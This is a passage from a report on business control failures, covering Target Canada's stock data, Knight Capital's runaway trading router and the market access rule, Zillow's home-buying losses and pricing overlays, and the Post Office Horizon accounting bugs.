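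The leases are better seen as a cause of the data problem than as a competing explanation. They set the schedule on which people typed in 75,000 products without checks, and they discouraged anyone from calling a halt. At a meeting in February 2013, a month before the first openings, two people warned Fisher about the supply chain, but neither proposed a delay. When an employee later asked what the company would do differently, Gregg Steinhafel, Target's chief executive, said he would renegotiate the property deal. Marc Wulfraat, a logistics consultant quoted by the Trade Commissioner Service, thought Target should have got one or two test shops working first. Target did open three test shops, which revealed the faults, but it left no time to fix those faults before the next 21 shops opened.

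The last months offer a rough test of whether better stock control would have been enough. The shelves were fuller, and managers forecast that fourth-quarter sales at existing shops would rise by about 6%, but the financial improvement they expected did not come. Brian Cornell, who had replaced Steinhafel, toured the Canadian shops and found stocked shelves but few customers. Insider Monkey's *Target Corporation (TGT)’s Earnings Conference Call Transcript* records him saying, on the call announcing the closure, that holiday sales and profits had still fallen short and that Canadians' opinion of the company had not improved enough.

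That suggests stock control was not the whole problem, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears. Customers who found empty shelves in 2013 may not have come back to see them restocked, and Target Canada had thought the damage serious enough to publish an apology video in June 2014. Cornell also had reasons to leave Canada that were unrelated to stock. Fortune (2015) described the venture as a distraction from an American business with nearly $75 billion in sales that needed money and attention.

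Bad data and inflated forecasts clearly wrecked the launch and probably made the business fail sooner. It is much less clear that accurate data would have saved it. Even in January 2015, after making most of the repairs, Target could not find a plan to make the Canadian shops profitable before 2021.

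## Knight Capital's trading router, 2012

On the morning of 1 August 2012, a program at Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, bought and sold unwanted shares for 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. This happened because the program was not counting the shares it had already bought, much like a reordering program that ignores stock on order. Knight had far less time to catch the error than Target Canada's managers, who had months to notice that their stock records were wrong.

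Knight was a broker-dealer, a firm that trades shares both for customers and for itself. It accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The fullest account of the failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case against Knight by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings, so no court has tested them.

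### How the router lost its count

An order router is software that decides where to send orders to buy and sell shares. A US stock trades on several exchanges and private venues, and the one with the best price may offer only a few hundred shares, so a router often has to split an order. Knight's router, SMARS, received a "parent" order and sent out smaller "child" orders until it had filled the parent. To buy 500 shares for a customer, for example, it might send five child orders for 100 shares each. It can stop at 500 only if something counts the shares already bought.

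Power Peg, an old feature of the router, counted the shares filled so that it would stop sending child orders once the parent order was full. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers, where an incoming order could still activate it. In 2005 Knight wanted the counting function for another application and moved it to an earlier point in the router's code. After that, Power Peg would keep sending child orders even when the parent order was full. Knight neither retested Power Peg after the change nor deleted it.

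The New York Stock Exchange planned to start a scheme for small investors' orders on 1 August 2012, and Knight wrote new router code so that its customers could take part. Knight marked orders for the scheme by reusing a flag, a yes-or-no setting that had once switched on Power Peg. Reusing the flag was safe only if the new code replaced the old Power Peg code on every server.

Knight began installing the new code on eight servers on 27 July, a few at a time, but a technician missed one. No written procedure required a second technician to check the work, and nobody did. From then on, the same flag would invoke the new scheme on seven servers and start Power Peg on the eighth.

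### The first 45 minutes of trading

When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers processed the flagged orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which sent out child orders continuously, regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached the router.

Only 212 customer orders, which the SEC describes as small, went through the faulty code. In trying to fill them, the router made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares, or about 1.9 million shares per customer order. It made roughly 1,500 trades a second, but the average trade was for only about 100 shares, so a limit on the size of each order would probably have let most of the router's orders through.

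Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks that it had not meant to buy. It was also short about $3.15 billion in 74 other stocks, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back. The net position was only about $350 million, so anyone watching that figure alone would have seen about a twentieth of the total exposure.

The loss averaged about $10 million a minute, although Knight could not know the total until it had sold the shares. Knight's own trades probably increased the loss by moving prices. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. When a firm drives up a price by buying, the price tends to fall back by the time the firm sells.

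The loss also caused Knight serious problems with its net capital, the reserve of liquid funds that American brokers must keep. In July 2013 its parent company combined with another trading firm, GETCO.

### Why nobody stopped it

Knight had a warning before the market opened at 9:30. From 8:01, some customers' orders for pre-market trading triggered automated emails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight's system sent 97 of these emails to a group of staff before the opening. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived or use them to diagnose the fault after the market opened.

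The SEC thought that Knight could have prevented the event by making these emails part of its system monitoring. That may be optimistic, because whoever opened the first one would have had to know what Power Peg was, nine years after Knight stopped using it, and work out what the message implied before 9:30. Nobody was responsible for answering the emails, so nobody got as far as trying to interpret them.

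Most of Knight's checks for mistakes ran before orders reached the router. The 212 orders passed because they contained no mistakes. The error arose inside the router, and Knight had no check that compared the orders leaving it with those that had gone in. This comparison, the simplest form of reconciliation, could have exposed the fault within seconds. Knight also capped the price of each order at 9.5% above or below the market, but the cap did not limit the number of orders. It also did not apply to these 212, which Knight had received before the opening and meant to send to the opening auction.

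The unwanted shares piled up in an internal account called the 33 Account. Knight used it to temporarily hold several kinds of positions, including trades that its systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a limit of $2 million, counting purchases and short sales together, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order.

If the positions grew at an even rate, they passed $2 million in less than a second. A limit of $50 million, set high to allow for busy days, would have cut off the router after about 20 seconds, with a loss of about $3.5 million if losses grew in proportion. By these rough figures, even a very loose limit would probably have prevented almost all of the loss.

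One of Knight's trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. Other groups had position limits, but these excluded unfilled orders.

When trading opened, senior staff saw positions accumulating in the 33 Account on a program called PMON, which showed positions after the trades had taken place and could not prevent new ones. PMON sent no alerts and did not display limits, so viewers had to remember the account's $2 million limit. It also lagged when trading was heavy, and its reports that morning were inaccurate. Because the account collected positions from several sources, the staff could not quickly identify the source of the new ones.

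Knight had no procedures to guide its staff in such an emergency. It relied mainly on its technology team, who looked for the cause while the router went on trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which is a common way to undo a bad installation. But incoming orders still carried the flag, which now started Power Peg on those servers too.

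The team would have done better to disconnect the router before looking for the cause. That would have been disruptive, because the router alone handled about 1% of all trading in listed American shares, and a technician might well hesitate to disconnect it without clear authority. The SEC concluded that Knight needed to tell its technology staff when to disconnect a faulty system. Without that guidance, Knight spent the 45 minutes unable to determine reliably what it owned, explain why it was trading or stop the trading.

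### The market access rule

The United States already had a rule meant to prevent this kind of accident. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. It applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or a similar venue, and to brokers that let customers trade through their connection.

The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires two financial checks before a broker sends an order. The first rejects any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past an exposure limit that the broker has set in advance. The second rejects orders that look like mistakes because their price or size is out of range or because they duplicate earlier orders. The broker must apply the price and size limits either to each order or to all the orders sent over a short period. Knight's child orders were so small that only limits on the total over a period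 would have helped.

Brokers must also run some legal checks in advance, such as blocking orders for shares that a customer may not trade. They must keep unauthorised people off the trading system and send surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades.

The broker must keep the checks under its "direct and exclusive control". The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that nobody else may adjust them, and that the broker must be able to monitor and adjust them in real time. The broker can use software from an exchange or another supplier, but it cannot rely only on the supplier's assurance that the software works. It may delegate some of the legal checks to a customer that is also a registered broker, but not the financial ones. The staff also say that an order needs automated checks if any electronic system is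 involved in carrying it out, so a person watching PMON would not be enough.

At least once a year, the broker must review whether its controls are effective, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

The SEC found that Knight had broken most of these requirements:

| Part of the rule | What it requires | What Knight lacked |
|---|---|---|
| (b) | A documented system of controls and supervisory procedures | A complete description of its controls, and procedures for installing code and handling emergencies |
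| (c)(1)(i) | Rejecting orders that would exceed a preset total | A firm-wide limit that could block an order |
| (c)(1)(ii) | Rejecting erroneous orders | Adequate checks on orders leaving the router |
| (e)(1) | A review of the controls at least once a year | A review that considered whether the router might malfunction |
| (e)(2) | Yearly certification by the chief executive | A certificate stating that the controls complied |

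Knight also broke the rules on short selling. The router marked short sales as ordinary sales, and Knight had not made sure it could borrow the shares to deliver to the buyers.

In the settlement, Knight agreed to a censure, an order not to break the rules again, and a $12 million penalty, equal to a little over one minute of the morning's losses. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to examine how it wrote and installed software, how it responded to emergencies, and whether its firm-wide limits could block an order automatically. Knight could propose alternatives to the consultant's recommendations, but had to follow the consultant's decision if they could not agree. Within 180 days of certifying that Knight had made the changes, the consultant had to return and report on whether they were working. Knight could not dismiss the consultant without the approval of the SEC's staff.

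### A rule already in force

All of this was law well before 1 August 2012. Brokers had to start complying on 14 July 2011, and the last requirements took effect that November. Knight's compliance department had assessed the firm's controls before the July deadline and concluded that they satisfied the rule.

In the assessment, staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. They did not ask what would happen if the router malfunctioned or consider that PMON could not block an order. Later reviews had the same gaps. Employees disagreed about whether some of the written procedures required them to evaluate a control or only to note that it existed. The description of Knight's controls omitted one trading desk until July 2012, though that desk had been making erroneous trades for months.

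Knight had also had a warning about that desk in October 2011, when the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. After a weekend disaster recovery test, the desk kept using the test data on Monday morning to quote prices in the real market. Knight responded by restricting the system's hours, making it stop quoting after a trade, and adding an item to a checklist. Nobody asked whether other systems might also send bad orders, or what would stop them.

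In March 2012, the chief executive signed the yearly certificate. Eight senior employees had already signed similar statements, and all of them believed that Knight complied. The SEC objected that the certificate mentioned only "processes" to comply, a drafting error that the chief executive had not noticed. The error did not affect what happened in August, because the chief executive would have signed a correctly worded certificate just as sincerely, and it would have been false.

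In the rule's defense, Knight seems to have broken it, and a firm with a working limit would probably have lost a small fraction of the money. The rule required the stop that Knight lacked. But it left Knight to judge its own compliance, and the SEC published its findings fourteen months after the loss. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the rule, so in 2012 no broker had yet seen the agency penalize another for breaking it.

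### Later enforcement

The next big accident came only a year later, although brokers should have improved as the rule aged if inexperience was the trouble. On 20 August 2013, Goldman Sachs, which had just introduced new trading software, sent about 16,000 mispriced orders for options in less than an hour (SEC, 2015). Options are contracts to buy or sell at a set price. MarketWatch's *Goldman Sachs Pays $7 Million SEC Penalty For Erroneous Options Trades* (2015) reports that every order had a price of $1. ThinkAdvisor's *Goldman Sachs Pays Fine for Roiling Options Market in 2013* (2015) reports that about 1.5 million contracts changed hands before many of the trades were undone. Goldman paid a $7 million penalty.

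Other firms had working limits but set them far too high. The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) describes a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, for which Merrill Lynch allowed single orders of up to 5 million shares, or about three months' trading. Some of its strategies had limits of 25 million shares, which it cut to 50,000 after the investigation began. Between late 2012 and mid-2014, Merrill's erroneous orders disrupted the market at least 15 times, and two stocks briefly fell by 99%. Its $12.5 million penalty was then the largest under the rule, just above Knight's.

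The rule makes such limits possible because it gives no figures. The SEC's staff leave the number to the broker's "reasonable business judgment", but expect the broker to be able to show how the limit meaningfully restricts its exposure. A fixed figure would suit few firms, since an order that is routine for a large bank could ruin a small broker. But this flexibility also lets a firm settle for a limit so high that it never blocks an order.

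Liquidnet, which runs private trading venues, set arbitrary limits for its customers and, like Knight, lacked an automatic stop. The SEC's *In the Matter of Liquidnet, Inc* (2025) covers roughly 2019 to 2023, when the firm gave nearly all of the customers concerned a default limit of $1 billion, whatever their finances. The system issued an alert at 80% of the limit, but it did not block an order that took a customer's combined total over the limit. In the SEC's example, a customer who had already traded $900 million could place another order for $125 million, which would go through without a further alert.

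Liquidnet knew about the gap by 2020 and closed it in early 2023. Its chief executive nevertheless certified compliance in 2020 and 2023, and signed no certification in 2021 or 2022. The available records indicate that no customer exceeded a limit, so the gap seems to have caused no financial losses. The firm paid $5 million, according to Reuters' *Liquidnet pays $5 million fine to settle US SEC charges*, but the fine also covered its failure to protect customers' confidential trading information.

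People can also switch off or overrule a control, as Target Canada's analysts did with replenishment. In one such case, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American brokers, fined GTS Securities $100,000. FX News Group's *FINRA fines GTS Securities for failing to prevent entry of erroneous orders* reports that from October 2019 until at least January 2022, the firm had no written procedure for when staff could disable its price controls.

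Some firms were fined for faults they had already promised to fix. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures* describes a broker that set one of its size limits at five times a stock's average daily volume, and later cut it to 30% of that volume. The broker also had no proper system for reviewing "soft blocks", which hold up a suspicious order until a trader decides whether to release it. Its predecessor firm had settled with four regulatory bodies over the same two problems in September 2023 and said that it had fixed them or was fixing them, but it had not done so.

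FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations* appears to describe the same case and reports that the review of soft blocks was missing until July 2025. The fine was $85,000, part of a total of $225,000. Penalties of that size are unlikely to worry a large broker. The risk of a loss like Knight's should be a much stronger reason for it to fix its controls.

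FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) lists failings that its examiners still find thirteen years after Knight's failure, though the rule is no longer new. Some brokers set no reasonable limits, or cannot show why they chose the ones they have. Others raise a limit for the day without making sure it goes back down, exempt some types of order from the checks, or run several separate control systems without adding up the results.

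An enforcement record is a poor measure of a rule's overall value, though, because it contains only the failures. When a check rejects a bad order, there is usually no accident to investigate, so these cases don't show how many accidents the rule has prevented. A broker that installed a proper stop because of Knight would not appear in them.

The cases show that the yearly certificate is a weak safeguard. Knight's chief executive signed one in good faith, Liquidnet's chief executive signed one even though the firm had known of a gap for years, and the SEC found Merrill's certificates for 2013 and 2014 defective too. FINRA recommends a more direct safeguard, regularly testing whether a block takes effect when an order crosses the limit. At Knight, a test order large enough to take the 33 Account past $2 million would have gone through.

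## Zillow's automated home buying, 2018–2021

Zillow, an American property website, bought houses intentionally, unlike Knight Capital, whose router bought shares the firm never meant to buy. By November 2021 Zillow held about 9,800 houses and had agreed to buy another 8,200, according to Wall Street Journal figures relayed by RISMedia (2021). The company knew how many homes it had but had lost confidence in its estimates of what they would sell for.

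### How Zillow Offers worked

Until 2018 Zillow earned most of its revenue from advertising and from referring customers to estate agents. Its best-known product was the Zestimate, a computer estimate of a home's current value, which it published for over 100 million American homes. In April 2018 it started Zillow Offers, which bought homes from their owners for cash, repaired them and put them up for sale. Firms in this business are known as iBuyers, short for "instant buyers". Two of them, Opendoor and Offerpad, had started a few years earlier.

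An iBuyer has to estimate what a home is worth now and what it will sell for some months later, after repairs. In *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc.* (2022), an early ruling in a shareholders' lawsuit, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington described how Zillow originally did this. An owner who liked the Zestimate asked for an offer, and Zillow sent a pricing expert, who adjusted the figure. Computer models then estimated how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change in that time, and Zillow based its offer on the result.

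In its November 2021 letter to shareholders, quoted by WRAL TechWire, Zillow said it had aimed to be "a market maker, not a market risk taker", earning a small margin on each of many sales rather than profiting from rising house prices. This plan depended on forecasting prices three to six months ahead. Zillow wanted to come within 200 basis points, or 2%, of breaking even on each home. Its homes sold for about $386,000 on average in the third quarter of 2021, so the target allowed a profit or loss of about $7,700 a home.

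With margins that thin, Zillow needed to sell many homes. When Richard Barton returned as chief executive in February 2019, he announced a target of buying and selling 5,000 a month.

### Project Ketchup

The following account comes from the shareholders' complaint, which relies partly on anonymous former employees. The district court summarised these allegations in its rulings, but no court has decided whether they are true.

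By early 2021 Zillow was missing its buying targets. Its models were underestimating how fast prices were rising, so its offers were too low and owners sold to other buyers. In February Zillow announced that in some markets the Zestimate would be its initial offer, which took the pricing expert out of that step. In June it announced an upgraded Zestimate that would react faster to the market.

Meanwhile, managers had begun a programme called Project Ketchup to catch up with Zillow's rivals. They applied "overlays", systematic increases to the price that the algorithm and the pricing analysts had reached, and purchases more than doubled in a single quarter. The district court's 2022 ruling gives the average overlay as 4% to 8% across all markets between about June and August. A later ruling in the same case, *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington,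 2024), puts it at up to 7%. On a $386,000 home, 7% is about $27,000, more than three times the loss that Zillow's target allowed.

Zillow also tried to save money by doing fewer repairs and paying contractors less for them. Many contractors turned down the work, and unrepaired homes piled up.

Zillow does not seem to dispute that it used overlays, or manual adjustments. The Ninth Circuit's appeal ruling, *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2025), records Zillow's argument that it did not reveal the overlays until 9 and 17 November 2021, which implies that it did reveal them then. Claims about how large they were, why managers used them and how much damage they did are still allegations. Zillow Group's *Reply Brief for Petitioners* (2026) describes them as a way to react better to volatile prices.

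That defence has some merit, because adding 5% is a reasonable temporary fix for a model known to run 5% low, provided that somebody keeps checking whether it still does. But unlike a pricing expert who finds a damp cellar, a manager who raises every offer to meet a buying target adds no information about the houses that the model lacks, and the increase can cancel out the expert's deduction for the cellar.

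### A forecast that expects prices to keep rising

A forecasting model learns from past sales, so its forecasts can be wrong when the market changes. In this invented example, prices have risen by 1.5% a month throughout the period the model learned from. A home is worth $300,000 today, and the buyer expects to resell it in four months. The model forecasts a price of 300,000 × 1.015⁴, or about $318,400. The buyer subtracts $12,000 for repairs and other costs and $3,000 for profit, and offers $303,400.

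| Actual price growth per month | Resale price | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5%, as forecast | $318,400 | $3,000 profit |
| 0.5% | $306,000 | $9,400 loss |
| None | $300,000 | $15,400 loss |

The buyer loses money even though the home's price never falls. American house prices overall did not fall in 2021 either, though they rose more slowly later in the year.

Buying more homes does not reduce the average error when a firm misjudges the whole market, because its estimates are all wrong in the same direction. If it instead misjudges 10,000 homes by about 5% each for unrelated reasons, the errors largely cancel and the average error is only about 0.05%.

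Testing the model on recent sales may not reveal the problem, because those sales come from the same rising market. Making the model react faster helps, but sales take time to close, so a turn in the market still shows up late in its data. Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program* quotes Ali Wolf, chief economist at the housing research firm Zonda, as saying that "COVID broke our models". She was talking about economists and analysts generally, so Zillow was not alone in finding the market hard to predict.

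Zillow's high profit per home in the second quarter of 2021 was a warning. Jeremy Wacksman, its chief operating officer, told an investment conference that September that the company had made 5.76% per home, nearly three times the top of its target range of plus or minus 2%, and that a "good chunk" of this came from rising prices. Ackoff's test, which compares each predicted result with the actual one, would have flagged the quarter as a failure of control. A firm that misses its target by that much cannot predict its results well enough, and its next error may produce a loss.

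### Sellers choose which mistakes to accept

An iBuyer can lose money even if its estimates are right on average, because owners decide which offers to accept. Suppose a home is worth $300,000 and the algorithm is equally likely to estimate it 5% low, exactly right or 5% high. The iBuyer offers the estimated value, so its offer is $285,000, $300,000 or $315,000, which averages $300,000.

Now suppose owners know what their homes are worth and accept only offers at or above that value. They reject $285,000 and accept the other two. The iBuyer pays $307,500 on average, which is 2.5% too much. Economists call this adverse selection.

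The problem is hard to see in the algorithm's accuracy figures because the average error across all homes that received an offer would be zero. To detect it, the iBuyer would have to measure the error separately for the homes it bought, and it can't know that error for certain until it resells them.

Raising every offer by a fixed amount makes the overpayment much worse. The table shows 300 offers on such homes, 100 at each estimate, with a change of $15,000 (5% of the home's value) in either direction:

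| Change to every offer | Homes bought | Average overpayment | Total overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 lower | 100 | $0 | $0 |
| None | 200 | $7,500 | $1.5 million |
| $15,000 higher | 300 | $15,000 | $4.5 million |

With the higher offers, the iBuyer buys 50% more homes and overpays three times as much in total. It pays exactly what the extra 100 homes are worth, so the additional $3 million in overpayment goes to the other 200 owners, who would have sold anyway. A manager who watches only the number of purchases would think the higher offers were a success.

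Many real sellers, however, will accept less than their home is worth in return for a quick sale, and the iBuyer's business depends on them. If every owner in the example would accept $15,000 below value, all three would take the original offers, and the iBuyer would pay the right price on average.

Competition reduces that advantage. Suppose that two iBuyers' offers are each equally likely to be 5% too high, right or 5% too low, that their errors are unrelated, and that an owner with no idea of the home's value takes the higher offer. That offer is 5% too high in five cases out of nine, right in three and 5% too low in one, so the winner overpays by about 2.2% on average. Zillow's write-down includes every kind of overpayment, so it does not show how much of the loss came from selection.

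### From 5,000 homes a month to a stock problem

The number of homes an iBuyer holds is roughly the number it buys each month multiplied by the months it keeps each one. If Zillow met its target of buying 5,000 homes a month and took four months to repair and sell each one, it would hold 20,000 homes worth about $7.7 billion. Overestimating their prices by 2% would cost about $154 million. If a shortage of contractors doubled the time to eight months, the inventory and the cost of a 2% error would also double. The error itself would probably grow, because prices are harder to forecast eight months ahead than four.

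Zillow sold 3,036 homes in the third quarter of 2021. At that pace, it would have needed almost ten months to sell the 9,800 homes it held and another eight to sell those it had agreed to buy. Its plan relied on forecasts three to six months ahead.

Retailers with surplus stock mainly pay to store and finance it, but for Zillow, changes in price mattered far more. Zillow Group (2021) reported $15.7 million of interest in its home-buying division for the third quarter and a write-down of about $304 million on homes it had overpaid for.

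On 18 October Zillow confirmed that it had stopped making new purchase commitments for the rest of the year, and blamed a backlog of repairs. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that Zillow was trying to sell about 7,000 homes to institutional investors for roughly $2.8 billion (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2021). On 2 November Zillow announced that it would close Zillow Offers and cut about a quarter of its staff, roughly 2,000 people.

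Zillow also expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had yet to buy. It had paused new commitments in October but still had to honour contracts for 8,200 homes. At its average sale price, those homes were worth about $3.2 billion, roughly as much as all its cash and investments. An exposure limit would have needed to count those contracts as well as the homes Zillow already owned.

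Zillow did better than Target Canada or Knight on the three questions that define loss of control. It could count its homes and contracts, but it had trouble explaining its results and could not stop in time to avoid buying thousands of homes on which it already expected a loss.

### Whether the algorithm or the targets failed

Barton said that house prices had proved far less predictable than Zillow expected, and that a larger business would make its earnings too volatile. In the shareholder letter, quoted in ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*, Zillow added that Zillow Offers could be consistently profitable only at a scale that needed "too much equity capital". Zillow has since argued in court that its models and repair work improved, but not enough to make the business viable.

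The shareholders' lawyers blame the managers. They argue in Hagens Berman's *Brief in Opposition* (2026) that Zillow doubled its purchases by overriding the pricing model before fixing it. They point out that Barton admitted to pricing errors of up to 7%, about the size of the largest overlays.

Zillow expected to lose between $544 million and $569 million over the two quarters, about 8% of what 18,000 homes would be worth at its average sale price. Overlays of 4% to 8% could account for much of that loss, but a forecast that was 8% too high would have produced the same loss without any overlays. Distinguishing between these explanations would require the algorithm's original price for each home, the price Zillow paid and the eventual sale price.

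Neither the shareholders nor Zillow can blame only the model or only management. The shareholders say managers stepped in because the model was setting prices too low. Zillow says its forecasts were dangerously volatile, which makes it hard to justify doubling purchases that summer. Most plausibly, the algorithm could not keep up with an unusual market, and the pressure to grow turned its errors into a much larger loss. Growth targets also weakened the human review that might have limited the damage. An analyst who thought a price was too high was working against the company's main goal, and a manager could add several per cent to the price after the analyst had finished.

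### Opendoor in the same market

Opendoor faced the same national market as Zillow. The shareholders' lawyers say that Zillow's competitors announced they were still open for business when Zillow paused its home buying. Opendoor kept buying homes after Zillow left and was still doing so in 2025, though it lost about $1.4 billion in 2022, when mortgage rates rose and the housing market weakened.

The 2021 market did not force every iBuyer to close, which is evidence against the idea that unpredictable prices alone ended Zillow Offers. Opendoor's algorithm was not necessarily better, since the two firms may have bought different kinds of homes in different cities. They also had different reasons to continue. Zillow's advertising and referral business made $130 million before tax in the same quarter that home buying lost $422 million, so Zillow had a profitable business to protect. Opendoor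 did not. Opendoor's loss in 2022 suggests that its survival in 2021 was poor evidence that it could handle the next change in the market.

### The shareholders' lawsuit

The lawsuit is about what Zillow told investors, not whether it ran Zillow Offers competently. On 5 August 2021 the company credited its surge in purchases to better pricing models and strong demand. The shareholders say this was misleading because it left out the overlays. The lawsuit covers people who bought Zillow shares between 5 August and 2 November. The shares fell 32% over two days in November.

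The district court let most of the claims proceed in December 2022 and allowed a class action in August 2024. The Ninth Circuit upheld the class action in September 2025, without deciding whether fraud had occurred. KSL's *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action* reports that Zillow's lawyers maintained the company had disclosed the risks of a new business that "simply did not work out". The Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's appeal on 5 October 2026.

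Just over three weeks later, Zillow agreed to settle. *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action* (Stempel, 2026) reports that the company will pay the full amount in cash, about $48 million of it from insurance, and admits no wrongdoing. The settlement still needs a judge's approval. If approved, it will prevent the trial scheduled for September 2027, and Zillow may never have to show publicly what its algorithm would have paid for those homes without the overlays.

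## The UK Post Office's Horizon accounts, from 1999

Horizon is the accounting system that the British Post Office, a state-owned company, has used for its branches since 1999. The Post Office relied on Horizon to determine whether money was missing from a branch. This was not delegation in the strict sense, because Horizon had no authority to commit money and, unlike Zillow's pricing software or Knight's router, never bought anything. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office usually assumed that the loss was real and demanded the money from the person who ran the branch. About a thousand people were prosecuted.

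Most branches belong to subpostmasters, self-employed people who run a post office counter under contract, often inside their own shop. Fujitsu, a Japanese computer company, developed Horizon through a British subsidiary. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), a public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, found that some Fujitsu employees knew before the launch that Horizon could show losses and gains that did not exist. Subpostmasters began to complain almost as soon as they started using Horizon.

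In 2016 a group of subpostmasters, which grew to 555, sued the Post Office in the High Court. The judge accepted their main arguments in two rulings, one on their contracts and one on Horizon (Fraser, 2019).

### How a branch balanced its accounts

A subpostmaster looks after cash and stamps that belong to the Post Office. Customers pay bills, make deposits and collect pensions, and the clerk enters each transaction in Horizon. At the end of the accounting period, which was a week at first and about a month from 2005, staff count the cash and stock and enter the totals. Horizon compares them with the amounts the branch should have according to its records.

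Suppose a branch starts with £10,000 in cash, takes in £42,000 and pays out £45,000. It should have £7,000 left, and the staff count £7,000. But if Horizon records one £2,000 deposit twice, it calculates that the branch should have £9,000 and shows a £2,000 shortfall. The screen would look the same if the branch really should have had £9,000 and a clerk had taken £2,000.

Counting the cash is a proper reconciliation because the count does not come from Horizon. But a mismatch does not show whether the cash or the record is wrong, so somebody has to investigate. When a Target Canada shop had an empty shelf and a record of 12 shirts, the sensible repair was to correct the record. The Post Office instead treated Horizon's record as correct and charged branch managers for the difference.

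The usual contract made subpostmasters responsible for losses caused by their own negligence, carelessness or error, and for any losses caused by their assistants. The Post Office treated this as covering any shortfall Horizon showed. Subpostmasters had to deal with the shortfall before they could start the next accounting period and continue trading normally. They could put in their own money or, for larger sums, "settle centrally", which moved the shortfall to an account from which the Post Office collected it as a debt.

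Until 2005 a subpostmaster could leave a disputed sum in a suspense account, a temporary holding account, while someone looked into it. The Post Office then removed that option. Horizon had no button for disputing a figure, so a subpostmaster who disagreed had to accept it and telephone a helpline. Some who could not pay the shortfall entered a cash total that matched Horizon's to keep the branch open. That was a false statement, and the Post Office could prosecute them for false accounting even if no money had been missing.

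### Faults that created shortfalls

Fraser identified 29 bugs, errors and defects, each of which Fujitsu later reviewed in *The BED Report* (2021). They worked in different ways, and not all of them caused a shortfall in a branch's accounts.

The **Dalmellington bug** took its name from a branch in Scotland whose postmistress also provided part-time "outreach" services in nearby villages. She received cash at the main branch and transferred some of it to the outreach service by scanning a bar code. The Post Office's *Draft Response* to a union's questions dates the faulty transfer to 8 October 2015. According to Bell, in *The Dalmellington Error in Horizon*, a summary he wrote for the Post Office, she sent £8,000, but Horizon repeated the receipt three times:

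| | Horizon's record | Actual cash |
|---|---|---|
| Sent from the main branch | £8,000 | £8,000 |
| Received by the outreach service | £32,000 | £8,000 |

Horizon recorded £32,000 arriving when only £8,000 had been sent, so the outreach service appeared to be £24,000 short. The records alone were enough to reveal the error, without a cash count. A check that matched each receipt to its transfer, or rejected a bar code that had already been scanned, would have stopped it at the counter.

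Fujitsu's incident log, the *Peak Incident Management System* (2015), records a similar problem at four other branches in the previous two months, but the High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors and Defects* (2019) dates the fault's effects from 2010. Bell says that the repair came in January after the Dalmellington incident. Fujitsu searched its records and found 112 duplicate receipts at 88 branches, and believed that the branches or the Post Office had corrected all but four. The Post Office's later checks evidently caught most of these errors, which is some defence of its accounting. This also means that the Post Office had been correcting symptoms of the same fault for five years without finding the cause.

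The Callendar Square bug, named after a branch in Falkirk, affected the original version of Horizon. Each counter in a branch kept its own copy of the branch's transactions, and the software sometimes failed to keep these copies the same. A clerk might transfer money between two tills, see no sign of the transfer at another counter and enter it again. Both entries could then reach the accounts, which would show a shortfall even though no cash was missing.

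The parties agreed that this bug was active from 2000 to 2006, and the judge concluded that its effects lasted until 2010. In early 2006, a Fujitsu engineer wrote that the problem had been around for years and affected several branches most weeks.

The **receipts and payments mismatch bug** occurred mostly between August and October 2010. If a clerk cancelled at a particular point while closing the accounts, the shortfall disappeared from the branch's screen but remained in the Post Office's central records. The subpostmaster would think the books balanced when, according to those records, she owed money.

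Staff from Fujitsu and the Post Office met to discuss repairs. One option was for Fujitsu to write the missing discrepancy back into the branch's accounts. The meeting notes record concerns that this might look like tampering and that branches would use the bug to dispute other shortfalls. It was reasonable to expect such disputes, which was a good reason to tell branches about the bug.

### Fujitsu's access to branch accounts

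The Post Office maintained for years, including to the BBC programme *Panorama* in 2015, that nobody outside a branch could change that branch's transactions. If true, this would have been strong evidence against a subpostmaster, because it would have ruled out everyone except the people working there.

Fraser found that Fujitsu staff could insert, change and delete transaction data without the subpostmaster's knowledge. In the original version of Horizon, they could insert an entry that looked as if someone in the branch had made it. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu employee, described this in his evidence. A Fujitsu manager initially contradicted him but accepted in a second statement that it was possible.

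Support staff had legitimate reasons for access, such as repairing damaged data, and a repair could make the accounts more accurate. But a subpostmaster could not distinguish a repair from her own transactions. In a support record from 2007, staff described a correction inserted at a branch and advised against telling the branch. Until 2015, some of Fujitsu's logs recorded only when people with special access logged on and off, not what they did. Nobody could later establish from those logs how many accounts Fujitsu had changed or whether the changes were correct.

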